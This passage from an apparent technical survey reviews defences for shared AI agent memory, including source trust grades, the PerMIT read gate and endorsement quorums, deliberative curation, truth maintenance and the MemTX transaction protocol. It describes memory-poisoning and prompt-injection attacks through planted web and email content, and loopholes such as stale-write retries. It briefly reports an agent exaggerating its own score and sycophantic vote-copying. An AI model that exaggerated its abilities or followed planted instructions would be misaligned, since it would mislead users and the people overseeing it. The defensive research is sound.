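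That threshold applies when there are two possible answers. By the formula, a report has no effect when *r* is 1/*n*, so with five possible answers the threshold would be 0.2. A source with a trust level of 0.3 could then make its answer win by repeating it. A team using this method should set its limits based on the number of possible answers, or count repeated reports only once.

Grading by reliability also helped with honest mistakes, but only where reports conflicted. On ordinary questions about past conversations, it did no better than keeping the latest report. In 48 invented scenarios with changing or contradictory statements, Nous gave the right current answer every time, compared with 67% of the time for keeping the latest statement and 90% for a language model that read all the statements. Nous judged reliability here by wording, and confident statements in these scenarios were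 usually true. In 12 further scenarios where the false statement sounded more confident, Nous was always wrong.

Limiting weak sources lowers accuracy when those sources are right. In the scenarios with conflicting reports, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% when true corrections came from a source with a trust level of 0.3. An attacker can also get around the limit by sending a false report through a tool that the memory trusts. In Singh's simulation, this attack worked every time unless the report kept the low trust level of its original source, as the weakest-link rule requires. Singh simulated this remedy but did not build the tracking that a real system would need, and assigned the trust levels by hand.

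### When a good source is wrong

A perfect chain of transmission can deliver a false claim if the source is faulty, as the published proof of the quantum Stein's lemma was. According to its documentation, ISNAD can give high grades to a fake publisher's claims if someone has registered that publisher as reliable.

Raja replies that the grades describe how a claim was handled, and that a separate check should judge its content. This separation is reasonable, but the content check can find a conflict only if the store already holds something relevant, so a new false claim from a sound chain would be used with a caveat. ISNAD now lets a team hold such claims for review in fields it chooses, such as medicine and law, which seems wise when a mistake could do serious harm.

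### Where the grades come from

Grading an agent requires measuring how often it was right. In 20 checked claims, an extractor with an 18% fault rate would show at least one error 98% of the time. A careful one with a 2% fault rate would still do so 33% of the time, so 20 checks may not separate them clearly. Even with only 20 checks per agent in each subject, grading ten agents in five subjects requires 1,000 claims with known answers, and each model update means starting again for that model.

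More checking does not help if the grading rule is poor. When Raja raised the number of checked claims per narrator and subject from 20 to 40, the share served fell from 10% to 5.9%, because the rule penalized reliable narrators too heavily for a few errors.

A team can begin with grades based on published benchmarks or a source's reputation. According to the notes for the earlier release of ISNAD, this raised the share of claims served from about 5% to 10%. Agents should not supply their own grades. In a ten-task test with Claude models, *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) compared ways of choosing an agent for each task. Choosing by claimed quality always picked the worst agent, which had exaggerated its score, and the answers averaged 8.90 out of 10. Choosing at random and choosing by verified quality both averaged 9.30, so even accurate grades brought no gain over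 chance in this small test.

Hadith scholars disagreed about grades. The modern Shia scholar Muhammad Asif Mohseni objected that early biographers had judged people who lived long before them without naming their sources. A grade is itself a claim that depends on its sources, so a knowledge store should also keep the evidence for each grade.

A test of ISNAD on 575,060 hadith chains also suggests that grading individual narrators is harder than combining their grades into a verdict on a chain. ISNAD's chain verdicts closely matched those of a rule-based convention, with a kappa of 0.87, but agreement on narrator grades was only 0.33. Software can combine grades consistently, but that does little to settle whether they are right.

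### Narrators with the same faults

Agents often make the same mistakes, as Kohli's panel of judges did. Shared mistakes make the weakest-link rule more accurate within a chain, because errors on the same claims do not accumulate. They also mean that agreement between chains is weaker evidence, even if the chains have no agent in common.

Raja compares this to the *madār*, a narrator through whom several supposedly independent chains pass. The software therefore does not count chains as independent if they share a source or a model family. This rule catches the obvious cases, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same developer agree more often when they are wrong.

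But a model's family may matter little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Their errors had an average correlation of about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of extreme values, and errors were not distinguishably more correlated in pairs from the same family than in other pairs. A rule based on model families would miss most of this overlap. According to its documentation, ISNAD cannot detect errors that models share because of similar training data.

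Unless a team has measured how often two agents make the same mistakes, it is safer to raise a claim's grade only when the second chain starts from separate evidence, such as another set of logs.

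## Letting users and agents endorse entries

A store can collect judgments about each entry instead of grading agents. Several users or agents read the exact text, and each records whether they accept it. One careless or dishonest acceptance is not enough to admit an entry, so the team does not have to trust any single checker. If an entry turns out to be wrong, the team can check the log to see who accepted it and what they saw.

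Public popularity already works a little like endorsement. *PerMIT* gives the example of a setup for coding agents that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in April 2026. Thousands of people adopted it, and thousands starred it on GitHub. But Karpathy was already well known, and most contributors to a shared store are not. A star also applies to a whole project, including anything the author adds later, whereas an endorsement in *PerMIT* applies only to the exact text the endorser saw.

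### The threat of poisoning

The main reason for this approach is the risk of poisoning. Agents save information from web pages, documents and emails, so an attacker without access to the store can still poison it by putting false or harmful content where an agent will read it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that such content can influence later sessions after being saved only once. In their tests on two agent systems, planted content ended up in memory about half the time. Agents that saved and reused more information were easier to poison. Defences that look for suspicious commands gave only partial protection, because a planted falsehood can look like any other fact.

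Dash and colleagues studied agents with private memories. *SMSR* (2026) notes that in a shared store, one user's interactions can affect the answers every later user gets. Closing the store to new entries would prevent this, but the store is useful because agents keep adding to it, and an attacker can add entries the same way.

### A gate between the memory and the agent

The gates in earlier sections control what agents write to the store. *PerMIT* instead lets agents save anything and controls what they can read and use. Everything in memory except what the user typed starts out untrusted. The agent that plans and acts cannot read untrusted text. A second model, the reader, can search that text but cannot use tools. When the reader finds something, the acting agent receives only a handle, a label that stands for the text without revealing it.

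Suppose a user asks the agent to email a dentist's phone number to a relative. An earlier web search left the number in memory, along with a planted instruction. The agent asks the reader for the number, receives a handle, and passes the handle to the email tool. This triggers a confirmation gate, which shows the user the exact text the tool would send, its source, and the original request. The user can reject the text if the reader picked up the planted instruction by mistake. If the text is the phone number and the user accepts it, the software saves a trusted copy, which the agent can read and use again with the email tool. Using it with another sensitive tool would require a new confirmation.

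A language model can make these decisions in the user's place. The researchers tested this on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of poisoning attacks on an email assistant. With no defence, up to 80% of attacks succeeded. With A-MemGuard, the consistency check mentioned earlier, up to 70% still succeeded. When a language model made the decisions, no attack succeeded on any of the seven agent models tested.

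The gate's decisions may explain only part of the defence's success. When the researchers had the gate accept everything, at most 10% of attacks succeeded on the four models they tested this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so the benchmark is a poor measure of how much a defence helps them. The gate also rejected useful information. Agents that checked their own requests rejected 3% to 14% of harmless ones, and two small verifier models rejected 5% to 34%.

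### What the two theorems guarantee

The researchers prove two theorems about this design. Under one of them, Action Integrity, every value that reaches a sensitive tool, such as the one that sends email, is one that the user typed or that someone at the gate approved, character for character, for that tool.

Reasoning Integrity concerns everything else the agent does. Suppose two runs start from the same trusted information and have the same user input, random choices by the agent and order of events, but the untrusted memories contain different text. If the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both runs, the agent behaves identically. Untrusted text can therefore influence the agent only through what the gate displays and the decisions made there.

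Both theorems assume that the software labels text by its true source, never alters a stored entry, and displays entries faithfully. Action Integrity also assumes that whoever accepts a value intends for that tool to use it. A verifying model can break this assumption by accepting something the user would not want. Reasoning Integrity does not depend on whether the decisions to accept entries are good.

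Lean, the proof assistant, has checked the core of both theorems for a single user, but the proofs about sharing entries between users are only on paper. Lean checks a mathematical model of the software, and the real software may differ from it. The researchers found a gap of this kind in the benchmark's version of another defence, which was meant to block all such attacks. In that version, the email search tool read untrusted text without flagging this to the component that blocks outgoing mail. With one agent model, 2 of 20 attacks succeeded in each of two setups.

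"Trusted" in these theorems means that a value has a known origin and that someone authorised its use, not that it is correct. If the web page had the wrong phone number and the user accepts it, both theorems still hold and the relative gets the wrong number. Each approval also covers only a single value, so a user who separately approves a recipient and a message has not necessarily approved sending that message to that recipient.

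### From one approval to community approval

Each confirmation also counts as a signed, logged endorsement. A user can publish a confirmed entry to a shared store, where other people's agents find it. Each of those people has to confirm the entry before using it, which adds another endorsement. When an entry has *N* endorsements for the same tool, it becomes "community-confirmed" for that tool, and later users can skip the confirmation. In the tests with live agents, *N* was 10.

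An endorsement counts only if it is that user's first logged decision on the exact text, so nobody can add weight by accepting the same entry twice. A user who accepted an entry can still reject it later.

A single rejection freezes promotion and flags the entry but does not delete it, because otherwise a hostile user could remove useful knowledge at will. The dispute goes to a panel of up to 31 people or agents, the next ones who need the entry and have not judged it before. They would have had to inspect it anyway. Twenty acceptances clear the entry, and twelve rejections remove it from the shared store. Those two thresholds add up to one more than the number of seats, so a full panel reaches exactly one of them. A cleared entry still needs its ten endorsements. Users who repeatedly start disputes and lose them cannot start more for a while.

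### How much a quorum adds

A quorum is the number of endorsements an entry needs. Suppose each honest verifier accepts a false entry with probability 0.1. If three verifiers err independently, all three accept the entry with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. If they always err together, the probability is 0.1, the same as with one verifier.

Most real groups fall between these cases. If 2% of false entries look convincing to every verifier, no quorum, however large, can bring the false-admission rate below 2%. Correlated errors are also why nine AI judges counted as about two independent votes.

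*PerMIT* gives an upper limit on the chance that a poisoned entry becomes community-confirmed in one attempt:

(1 − *q*)^(*N* − *f*) + P(at least *m* − *f*ₛ of *k* − *f*ₛ honest panelists accept)

Here *q* is the chance that an honest reviewer catches the entry, *k* is the number of panel seats and *m* is the number of acceptances needed to clear an entry. The attacker controls *f* identities, of which *f*ₛ can sit on a panel. The left-hand term covers an entry that no honest endorser rejects, and the right-hand term covers one that someone disputes and the panel wrongly clears.

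The researchers' main example has a quorum of 10, the 31-seat panel, and an attacker with two identities, one of them eligible for the panel.

| Chance that an honest reviewer catches the entry | No honest endorser rejects it | Panel wrongly clears it | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.07% | 0.83% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 10.4% |

Most of the risk comes from the panel, and a larger quorum does not reduce that part. A slight drop in reviewers' ability to catch poisoned entries affects the risk much more than the quorum size does. The 0.9% limit applies to each attempt, so an attacker who made 100 independent attempts could have up to a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The protocol therefore caps how many entries each identity can submit, but a reworded version of a rejected entry counts as new.

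The formula allows reviewers' errors to be correlated, but it requires *q* to hold for every honest reviewer, even after all the earlier ones have missed the entry. This is hard to satisfy, because an entry that has fooled nine reviewers is probably convincing, and more likely than average to fool the tenth. The researchers acknowledge that the limit becomes meaningless if no honest reviewer can recognize the poison.

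In five billion simulated attempts, none of the nine attack strategies tested exceeded the limit. The simulated reviewers had preset error rates, so this tests the protocol's rules, not the judgment of real reviewers. In a simulated community of 120 users sharing 122 entries, sharing saved each user an average of 2.36 confirmations, or 38%. If endorsers caught 40% of poisoned entries, raising the quorum from 3 to 14 lowered the upper limit from about 61% to 1% and required only 0.64 more confirmations per user.

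### Reviewers who share evidence

Verifiers are especially likely to err together if they rely on the same evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) simulated groups of three reviewers in which two approvals were enough to pass a risky change, such as deleting a copy of a database. When all three reviewers read the same faulty data, the group approved 97% of unsafe changes, even if the reviewers were nominally different models. When each reviewer had a separate source and only one source was faulty, the group approved 7%. The simulated reviewers were random draws with preset error rates, so these figures illustrate how shared errors affect a vote but do not predict how real models would behave.

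He and Yu propose a gate that calculates the smallest number of faults that could mislead enough reviewers to approve a change, and blocks the change if that number is too low. In the group with shared data, that number is one. They prove that adding reviewers cannot increase it unless the group requires more approvals, because any two reviewers who could approve a change before can still do so.

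This is a problem for *PerMIT*, because its gate shows every endorser the same text and the same source. If ten agents judge an entry only by how plausible it looks, the other nine may add little to the first one's opinion. Their endorsements are worth more if they have tried the advice in their own work or checked it against other records.

### Communities of up to 90 agents

The researchers also let agents build shared stores without human help. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service cases. Communities of 12, 24, 60 or 90 agents worked on telecom problems, wrote down what they learned, and reviewed one another's entries. All the agents in a community ran the same model. New agents then attempted each of 24 held-out tasks twice.

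The table shows average task scores with stores built by 90 agents. In the unfiltered version, new agents received shared entries whether or not the community had confirmed them.

| Model | No shared store | Community-confirmed entries | Unfiltered entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | 80% | 88% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79% | 89% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 96% | 97% | 100% |

Confirmed entries raised scores by an average of about 14 points for Claude and 11 for Kimi across all four community sizes. GLM-5 had little room to improve and gained nothing measurable. In a banking version of the test, none of the three models gained. The researchers attribute this to the banking agents being able to look up most of what they needed in searchable documents, while the telecom agents had to learn from experience. This suggests that a shared store is most useful for knowledge not written down elsewhere.

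The unfiltered stores scored higher for all three models, although the researchers did not test whether the differences were due to chance. For Claude, the confirmed store had 48 entries and the unfiltered one had 71. With no attacker present, the quorum seems to have kept out useful knowledge.

The quorum should help when someone plants harmful entries. The researchers submitted 12, and none became community-confirmed. This is encouraging, but with only 12 attempts the true promotion rate could be as high as about 22% (at 95% confidence). The test also did not cover agents that accepted a planted entry for their own use before any promotion. The planted entries were direct attacks, which may be easier to recognize than ordinary false claims.

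A quorum of 10 also needs a fairly large community. With 12 agents, a panel could never collect the 20 acceptances needed to clear a disputed entry, so the entry would stay frozen. Many teams have fewer than 12 agents and would need either lower thresholds, which give less protection, or a store shared with other teams.

### Borrowing from Wikipedia

Human communities such as Wikipedia have long decided together what to accept, and *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) adapts their methods to agents. An entry starts as "proposed" and may move to "under review", "active", "disputed", "superseded" or "retracted". A retracted entry can return only after a waiting period and with new evidence or a substantial revision.

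Most entries would become active because nobody objects within a few hours. An objection leads to an optional discussion and then a vote. If the vote is unclear, an arbiter decides, based mainly on whether the process was fair. Johnson argues that accepting entries by silence makes overly agreeable agents harmless, since nobody asks for their approval. But these agents are also unlikely to object. A false claim that nobody checks would become a fact by default, which *PerMIT* does not allow.

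Votes carry different weights. Each agent has a reputation score:

*r* = *α* / (*α* + *β*)

Both *α* and *β* start at 1. A good outcome, such as voting with the winning side or having an entry accepted, adds to *α*, and a bad one adds to *β*. An agent that was on the winning side in 17 of its first 20 votes would have a score of 18/22, or 0.82. Results count for less as they get older. The final weight also includes a second score, which is higher for agents that other trusted agents have usually agreed with.

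This rewards agreement with the group, so an agent that correctly opposes a mistaken majority loses influence. As a partial remedy, agents that approved an entry lose reputation if a later dispute leads to its retraction. Johnson concedes that the argument for the system is circular, because it assumes that honest agents already hold most of the voting weight. The system can help an honest majority stay in control, but it may not create one.

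Agents that break the rules face graduated sanctions, from a warning through limits on activity and suspension to a ban. An agent that seems to be malfunctioning first goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less while its operator repairs it.

### Why human rules work less well for agents

Sanctions deter people because people remember them. Many agents keep no memory between sessions, so a warning may have no effect on what they do next. Software has to enforce each restriction, and the operator has to fix the agent. A ban is also weak if the operator can create another agent in seconds. *PerMIT* has a similar weakness, because its upper limit assumes a known cap on the attacker's identities, and no such cap exists if attackers can freely create new ones.

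Human reviewers bring different knowledge, whereas agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Johnson's protocol lets any established agent join a review, so the reviewers may run on different models, but the protocol does not guarantee this.

Language models also tend to agree with others, which is known as sycophancy. If agents can see how a respected reviewer voted, they may copy the vote without assessing the entry. The protocol therefore hides all votes until voting closes.

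Johnson tested parts of the protocol in a simulation with 100 agents, which were simple programs with fixed behaviors, not language models. Some voted honestly, some approved everything, some were malicious, and 10% copied the reviewer with the highest reputation. The agents voted on 1,000 entries, about half of them good. Honest agents made up 40% of the agents in the milder scenario and 25% in the harsher one. The table shows the store error rate, counting mediocre entries as errors.

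| Rule | Milder scenario | Harsher scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 17.4% | 19.3% |
| Without discussion | 17.5% | 19.7% |
| Without reputation | 20.6% | 26.2% |
| With visible votes | 25.6% | 27.9% |
| Simple majority vote | 20.9% | 26.0% |
| One curator decides | 31.0% | 37.9% |
| Admit everything | 49.1% | 57.0% |

Hiding votes helped most in Johnson's simulation, and it is also the easiest measure to adopt. The size of the benefit depends on how many agents copy, a number Johnson chose. Reputation helped more when there were fewer honest agents. Discussion made no significant difference, but the simulation modeled it only as an increase in participants' accuracy.

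The full protocol admitted at least 97% of the good entries in both scenarios. Even so, with a store error rate of 17.4% and independent errors, the chance that five entries are all good is only 38%.

The simulation did not test acceptance by silence or arbitration. Johnson reports that no agent triggered a sanction and that removing sanctions changed nothing. But the results also list 3% to 7% of honest or malfunctioning agents as sanctioned, so at least one of these statements must be wrong. Either way, the simulation gives no evidence that sanctions help.

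Johnson also replayed 202,315 human ratings from Community Notes, which the social network X uses to add context to misleading posts. Both the protocol and a simple majority vote matched the system's own decisions about 99% of the time. The protocol was slightly better than the vote for notes with 5 to 15 ratings (99.5% against 98.0%), but worse for notes with more than 200 (95.0% against 98.2%). Reputation may therefore be most useful where only a few agents have reviewed an entry, which is probably the usual case in a team's store.

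## Admitting provisionally and repairing what was built on errors

Every gate described so far lets in some false claims. Even a 1% error rate leaves 100 false facts in a store of 10,000, and some true entries become false later, for example when a customer moves house. A team can therefore treat every admission as provisional. The store then records what each fact rests on, agents hold back actions they cannot undo, and a retraction extends to whatever other agents built on the fact. Xie and colleagues' defence did little once it could no longer send false claims back, which suggests that repair matters as much as detection.

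### Beliefs stored with their reasons

Researchers worked on this problem long before language models. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that runs beside a reasoning program and tracks which statements there are currently grounds to believe. The system gives each statement a node. Whenever the reasoning program draws a conclusion, it reports a justification, which links the conclusion to the statements it was drawn from.

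De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, summarizes Doyle's rules, under which a justification has two lists of statements and is valid when the system believes every statement on the first and none on the second. For example, the justification for "Version 2.3 is ready to ship" might have "the test suite passes" on its first list and "someone has reported a security flaw" on its second. If such a report arrives, the justification stops being valid.

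The system accepts a statement as long as at least one valid justification for it remains, and withdraws it when none does. A withdrawn statement lacks support but may still be true.

Justifications may not be circular. If the claim "ready to ship" is based on the passing tests, it cannot also be evidence that the tests pass. With complete records, this rule would prevent an early error from later being used as evidence for itself.

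The same records help locate a mistake. Suppose a customer reports that version 2.3 crashes at startup, which contradicts a stored conclusion that the version is stable. The system traces the justifications back to their assumptions and drops one. The trace narrows the search but cannot by itself identify which assumption was wrong.

### One retraction, five nodes

Suppose the coding team's store holds these five statements:

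| Node | Statement | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The test suite passes on version 2.3 | The test log |
| B | A pilot customer ran version 2.3 for a month without a crash | The customer's report |
| C | Version 2.3 is stable | A alone, or B alone |
| D | The new payment code works | A |
| E | Version 2.3 is ready to ship | C and D together |

The team discovers that the test run skipped half of the tests and retracts A. D had no other support, so the system withdraws it. C loses its justification from A but still has the one from B, so the system keeps it. E needs both C and D, so the system withdraws E too.

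If someone then runs the full suite and every test passes, A becomes a belief again. The system restores D and E from the stored justifications, so no agent has to repeat the reasoning.

C should remain only if B is separate evidence. If the pilot customer's report just quoted the team's test summary, the retraction should have removed both of C's supports. The truth maintenance system would remove both only if someone had recorded that the report depended on the summary.

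### Keeping rival assumptions side by side

Doyle's system maintains one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer objected that this makes it hard to compare two plausible answers, or to return to an earlier set of assumptions. His alternative labels each statement with every minimal set of assumptions needed to derive it.

In the example, A and B are the assumptions. C has the label {A}, {B} because it follows from either one. D and E each have the label {A}. E also follows from A and B together, but the system leaves that set out because A alone is enough.

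When the team learns that A is false, the system records {A} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that cannot hold, and removes every set containing A from the labels. C keeps {B}, while D and E have empty labels.

This design also works well when agents disagree. Suppose another agent reran the suite and reported a failure, and nobody yet knows which run to trust. The system records that the two reports cannot both be right. It rules out only conclusions that depend on both, and agents can still look up what follows from either one.

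The drawback is that *n* assumptions can form up to 2*ⁿ* sets, which is over a billion for 30 assumptions. The program avoids listing them all, but labels can still grow long. De Kleer acknowledges that the design suits tasks that call for many solutions and requires extra work when one is enough, and a team deciding whether to ship usually needs only one.

### Extending truth maintenance to several agents

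When several programs share conclusions, their designers must decide how far the programs have to agree. Huhns and Bridgeland (1991), in *Multiagent truth maintenance*, gave an algorithm that keeps each agent's beliefs consistent and makes the agents agree on the data they share. *Belief Revision in Multi-Agent Systems* describes a less strict approach, a distributed version of de Kleer's design that lets agents hold different views of the same fact if each view has a suitable justification.

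The choice of design affects how long belief revision takes. Dechter and Dechter (1994) studied networks in which at most one path connects any two points. In these networks, Doyle's kind of revision takes time proportional to the size of the knowledge base, while de Kleer's kind still takes exponential time. Even the five-node example is not such a network, because A reaches E through both C and D.

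These systems relied on programs that reported every inference they made. A language model may draw on something it read twenty steps earlier without mentioning it, so a modern store has to collect justifications in some other way, or its records will have gaps. Truth maintenance also revises only beliefs, so withdrawing E does not change the copies of version 2.3 that customers have already installed.

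### What a MemTX record contains

MemTX, the memory protocol by Li and colleagues that introduced the refund example, adds rules for actions. It treats saving an observation, accepting it as a belief, acting on it and repairing it as separate steps. Each record contains:

- an entity, an attribute and a value, such as order 841, refund eligibility, and "yes"
- the source, with a weight for its authority
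- the owner, the roles that may read or change the record, and whether it is private, shared or public
- links to the records it came from, which together form the dependency graph
- a type: belief, summary, profile, index entry, shared copy or tool action
- the period during which the value is valid
- the writer's confidence

A record is always in one of eight states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
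| Raw | An agent has recorded an observation |
| Tentative | An agent has drafted it as a claim |
| Validated | It has passed validation but is not yet a committed belief |
| Committed | The store has admitted it |
| Action-safe | The store has admitted it in a transaction meant to affect the outside world |
| Quarantined | It failed a check, or something it rested on fell; it may be validated again |
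| Superseded | A newer value has replaced it |
| Revoked | The store has withdrawn it for good |

In MemTX, agents work in transactions, a database term for a batch of operations with a defined beginning and end. When a transaction starts, MemTX takes a snapshot of the records the agent may see. Other agents normally cannot see an agent's drafts until it commits them. In scripted runs without a language model, letting agents read one another's drafts cut the share of cases handled correctly from 80% to 69%.

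### Four checks before admission

When the agent asks to commit a draft, MemTX applies four checks in order:

1. **Evidence.** The writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority of at least 0.9, as a user or a highly trusted tool would.
2. **Validity.** The current time must fall within the period for which the value holds.
3. **Conflict.** MemTX looks for other values of the same attribute. Two values can coexist if they apply to different periods. If a rival value entered the store after the agent's snapshot, the draft is out of date and fails, whatever its authority. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to the user. This check also rejects a draft that came from a revoked record or that would publish private information more widely.
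4. **Dependencies.** The draft fails if any record it rests on, however indirectly, is awaiting revocation.

None of these checks tests whether the order qualifies for a refund. The evidence check comes closest, but it depends on the writer's confidence, and confident agents are often wrong. When Li and colleagues removed it in scripted runs, the number of cases handled correctly stayed the same. MemTX is therefore better at catching claims that are stale, conflicting or out of bounds than claims that are false. A team could add a stricter gate before MemTX, such as a test on a separate machine.

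### The gate on irreversible actions

MemTX applies a separate gate only to tools whose effects an agent cannot reverse, such as those that send money or email. It blocks the call while any draft outside the agent's snapshot, including the agent's own, is still tentative. An agent must therefore commit its plan before using such a tool to carry it out.

The rule applies even when the draft is unrelated to the action. In a busy store, one agent's unfinished note about a delivery could hold up another agent's refund. The test cases had only one to three agents, so they would reveal little about such delays.

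A stronger form of the gate applies to transactions marked in advance as affecting the outside world. It also requires the snapshot to contain at least one action-safe record. That record need not concern the action either, so an action-safe note about another customer's address would satisfy the rule. The main tests with language models used only the weaker form.

Li and colleagues separately measured how much the stronger form hurt agents' performance. When they applied it to every transaction in a store whose records were not yet action-safe, agents correctly handled 13 to 17 fewer of the 56 harder test cases. Once the records had matured, the loss almost disappeared.

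### A refund for order 841

Suppose a lookup tool reports that order 841 qualifies for a refund, and the report is wrong. The claim goes through MemTX as follows:

1. A support agent drafts the claim, names the tool as its source, and tries to issue the refund. The gate blocks the call because the draft is still tentative.
2. The agent commits the draft. The tool has high authority, the claim applies today, no other record contradicts it, and nothing behind it is awaiting revocation. The store admits it.
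3. The agent tries again, and the refund goes out. Another agent uses the claim in a summary of the customer's account.
4. Someone notices the tool's error and revokes the claim. MemTX follows the dependency graph to everything that rests on it.
5. Any beliefs derived from the claim become revoked. The account summary goes into quarantine until an agent rebuilds it from the remaining sources. If the action were reversible, MemTX would record that someone must compensate for it. Because this one is not, MemTX logs the refund as a leaked effect.

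The customer still has the money. The gate created a short delay in which a correction could arrive, and the team can use the log to identify which payment to pursue. If the correction had entered the store between steps 1 and 2, the conflict check would have rejected the draft.

Under the weaker form of the gate, the agent could still issue the refund after the draft is rejected, because a rejected draft is no longer tentative. The protection therefore depends partly on the agent heeding the rejection.

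MemTX records an obligation to compensate for a reversible action but does not carry out the compensation. It also treats each tool as permanently reversible or irreversible, although a refund may be easy to cancel for an hour and impossible to cancel after it settles.

### Revoking everything, or keeping what has other support

In the five-node example, Doyle's truth maintenance system would keep C after A is retracted, because B still supports it. MemTX would revoke C along with D and E, because its links record that C came from A and B, but not that either alone would have been enough.

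Revocation is also final. To get C back, an agent has to propose it again from B, and the new claim has to pass the checks.

This is safer when agents keep poor records or when B might share A's mistake, but it also discards good conclusions. If 91% of stored facts are true, as with one of the gates in the earlier example, B is probably true and C should usually have been kept. A store that recorded separate justifications could keep such conclusions and still mark them for review.

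Li and colleagues' own tests of MemTX included two scripted cases with long chains of dependent records. In both, MemTX withdrew everything it should have, but the final belief was not rebuilt within the allotted steps. The protocol leaves rebuilding to the agent.

In *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities*, Doyle and Wellman (1990) suggested revising part of a large plan only if the expected benefit justifies the effort. Suppose rechecking a dependent fact takes ten minutes and acting on a false one wastes eight hours. Rechecking saves time on average if the chance that the fact is false exceeds 10/480, or about 2%. A team could recheck the facts behind an imminent release immediately and leave an old meeting summary in quarantine until somebody needs it.

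### What 5.5 million states covered

Li and colleagues checked by computer that the MemTX software follows its own rules, testing three properties. First, irreversible calls go through only when the gate's conditions hold. Second, after a retraction, no record that depends on the retracted one stays active, and every affected action has an entry in the log. Third, the store never contains an admitted record that depends on a revoked one.

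One check ran 10,000 random sequences of operations. Another covered every state reachable within ten steps in a small version of the system, with four records, three simultaneous transactions, two levels of risk and two types of record. It found no violations across 5,530,160 distinct states and 10,537,260 transitions. The researchers also found and fixed a bug that left some dependent records in place when a transaction was cancelled.

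The check is valuable because it ran on the actual software, whereas a proof about a model of the software could have missed that bug. But the exhaustive search covered only four records, one fewer than in the example above, so it could have missed a fault that needs a larger graph. The check also took the recorded links as given. If an agent never recorded that D came from A, MemTX would leave D in place after A was retracted and still satisfy all three properties.

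### Tests with scripted mistakes

Li and colleagues wrote 90 cases to test how MemTX works with language models. Sixty are traps, ten for each of six problems: bad tool results, writes that arrive too late, reading another agent's draft, contradictory values, private information leaking into shared records, and incomplete repair. The other 30 are ordinary tasks, so a system that blocks everything scores badly.

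In one trap, a credit analyst's agent reads a loan applicant's private bank records and drafts an internal assessment. A second agent then prepares a risk score for an outside investor and lists those records as sources. MemTX should refuse to publish the score. Each step looks reasonable on its own, and only the link between the score and its sources reveals the leak.

Another 56 cases, 40 traps and 16 ordinary tasks, are harder and often combine several problems. Grading used fixed rules throughout, with no AI judge. The table shows the share of cases handled correctly by MemTX and by the best of eight alternatives.

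| Model | 90 cases: MemTX | 90 cases: best alternative | 56 harder cases: MemTX | 56 harder cases: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.956 | 0.822 | 0.875 | 0.679 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.811 | 0.678 | 0.518 | 0.446 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.944 | 0.833 | 0.893 | 0.732 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.922 | 0.811 | 0.911 | 0.679 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.756 | 0.778 | 0.929 | 0.768 |

With GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, MemTX and the best alternative were statistically tied, getting 68 and 70 of the 90 cases right, respectively. The alternative was Cordon, a system that wraps agents' tool use in transactions, to which the researchers had added MemTX's cascading withdrawal. On the harder cases, MemTX led it 52 to 43.

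A separate test replayed the beliefs each system had admitted in 24 refund scenarios and counted irreversible actions based on a wrong value. MemTX caused none with any model. The modified Cordon caused such actions in a quarter of the scenarios with four of the models and in a sixth with the fifth. With GPT-5.5, where the two systems had tied, MemTX completed all 24 scenarios correctly and the modified Cordon completed half.

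The best evidence that admission checks are not enough comes from TOKI, a system that resolves contradictions when agents write to memory. With GPT-5.5, TOKI blocked or replaced 97% of the values it should have, compared with 92% for MemTX, but harm still followed in half of its refund scenarios. TOKI had no way to hold back an action or to withdraw anything based on a bad belief.

MemTX allowed 93% to 98% of legitimate actions, about the same as the alternatives, so it did not outperform them by refusing more. It never used over 10% more tokens than the alternative that used the most.

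The cases favor MemTX because the researchers built them around the failures it was designed to prevent. The researchers also reimplemented the rival systems themselves. The scores show that the protections work against these failures, but give little indication of how often they occur in ordinary use or how MemTX would handle plausible falsehoods that nothing in the store contradicts.

Removing any one of MemTX's conflict check, its rule about private sources or its cascading withdrawal lowered the score on the 90 cases by about 11 percentage points. Revoking summaries, beliefs and actions alike during repair, instead of treating them differently, made no measurable difference to the scores, but it left no record of which actions needed compensation. For a team with a simple store, following the dependency graph is evidently the part to build first.

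### Two ways around the protections

Some of the harder cases caused every system, including MemTX, to fail. An agent copied private content into a shared summary without naming the private record as a source, then acted on the summary. MemTX could not detect that the content was private because nothing linked the summary to the private record. All five models failed every case of this kind.

The same omission would undermine repair, because if an agent copies a false fact into a summary without recording its source, retracting the fact leaves the summary unchanged. Treating everything an agent has read as a possible source would catch more copying, but a single retraction might then quarantine hundreds of entries that never relied on the false fact.

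A stale write could also get through on a second attempt. Suppose one agent opens a transaction while the store lists a customer's address as Oak Street. Another agent then records a move to Elm Street. When the first agent tries to save Oak Street, MemTX rejects the draft because the Elm Street record was added after the transaction's snapshot. The agent retries in a new transaction, whose snapshot includes Elm Street. MemTX no longer treats the old address as stale and instead compares the authority of the two sources, so Oak Street may replace Elm Street.

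With three of the five models, this loophole let the stale value through in every such case, whichever memory system they used. MemTX with GPT-5.5 handled all of these cases correctly. Agents retry constantly, so the loophole is likely to matter in practice. One remedy would be to date each claim by when the agent observed it, since a retry would not change that date.

### MemTxn: supported updates and whole-state recovery

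*MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a separate system with a confusingly similar name, uses dates of this kind. It attaches chronological information to each claim and, when two claims conflict, shows the agent only the later one. An old address would keep its old date however often an agent resubmitted it, provided the agent reported the date correctly.

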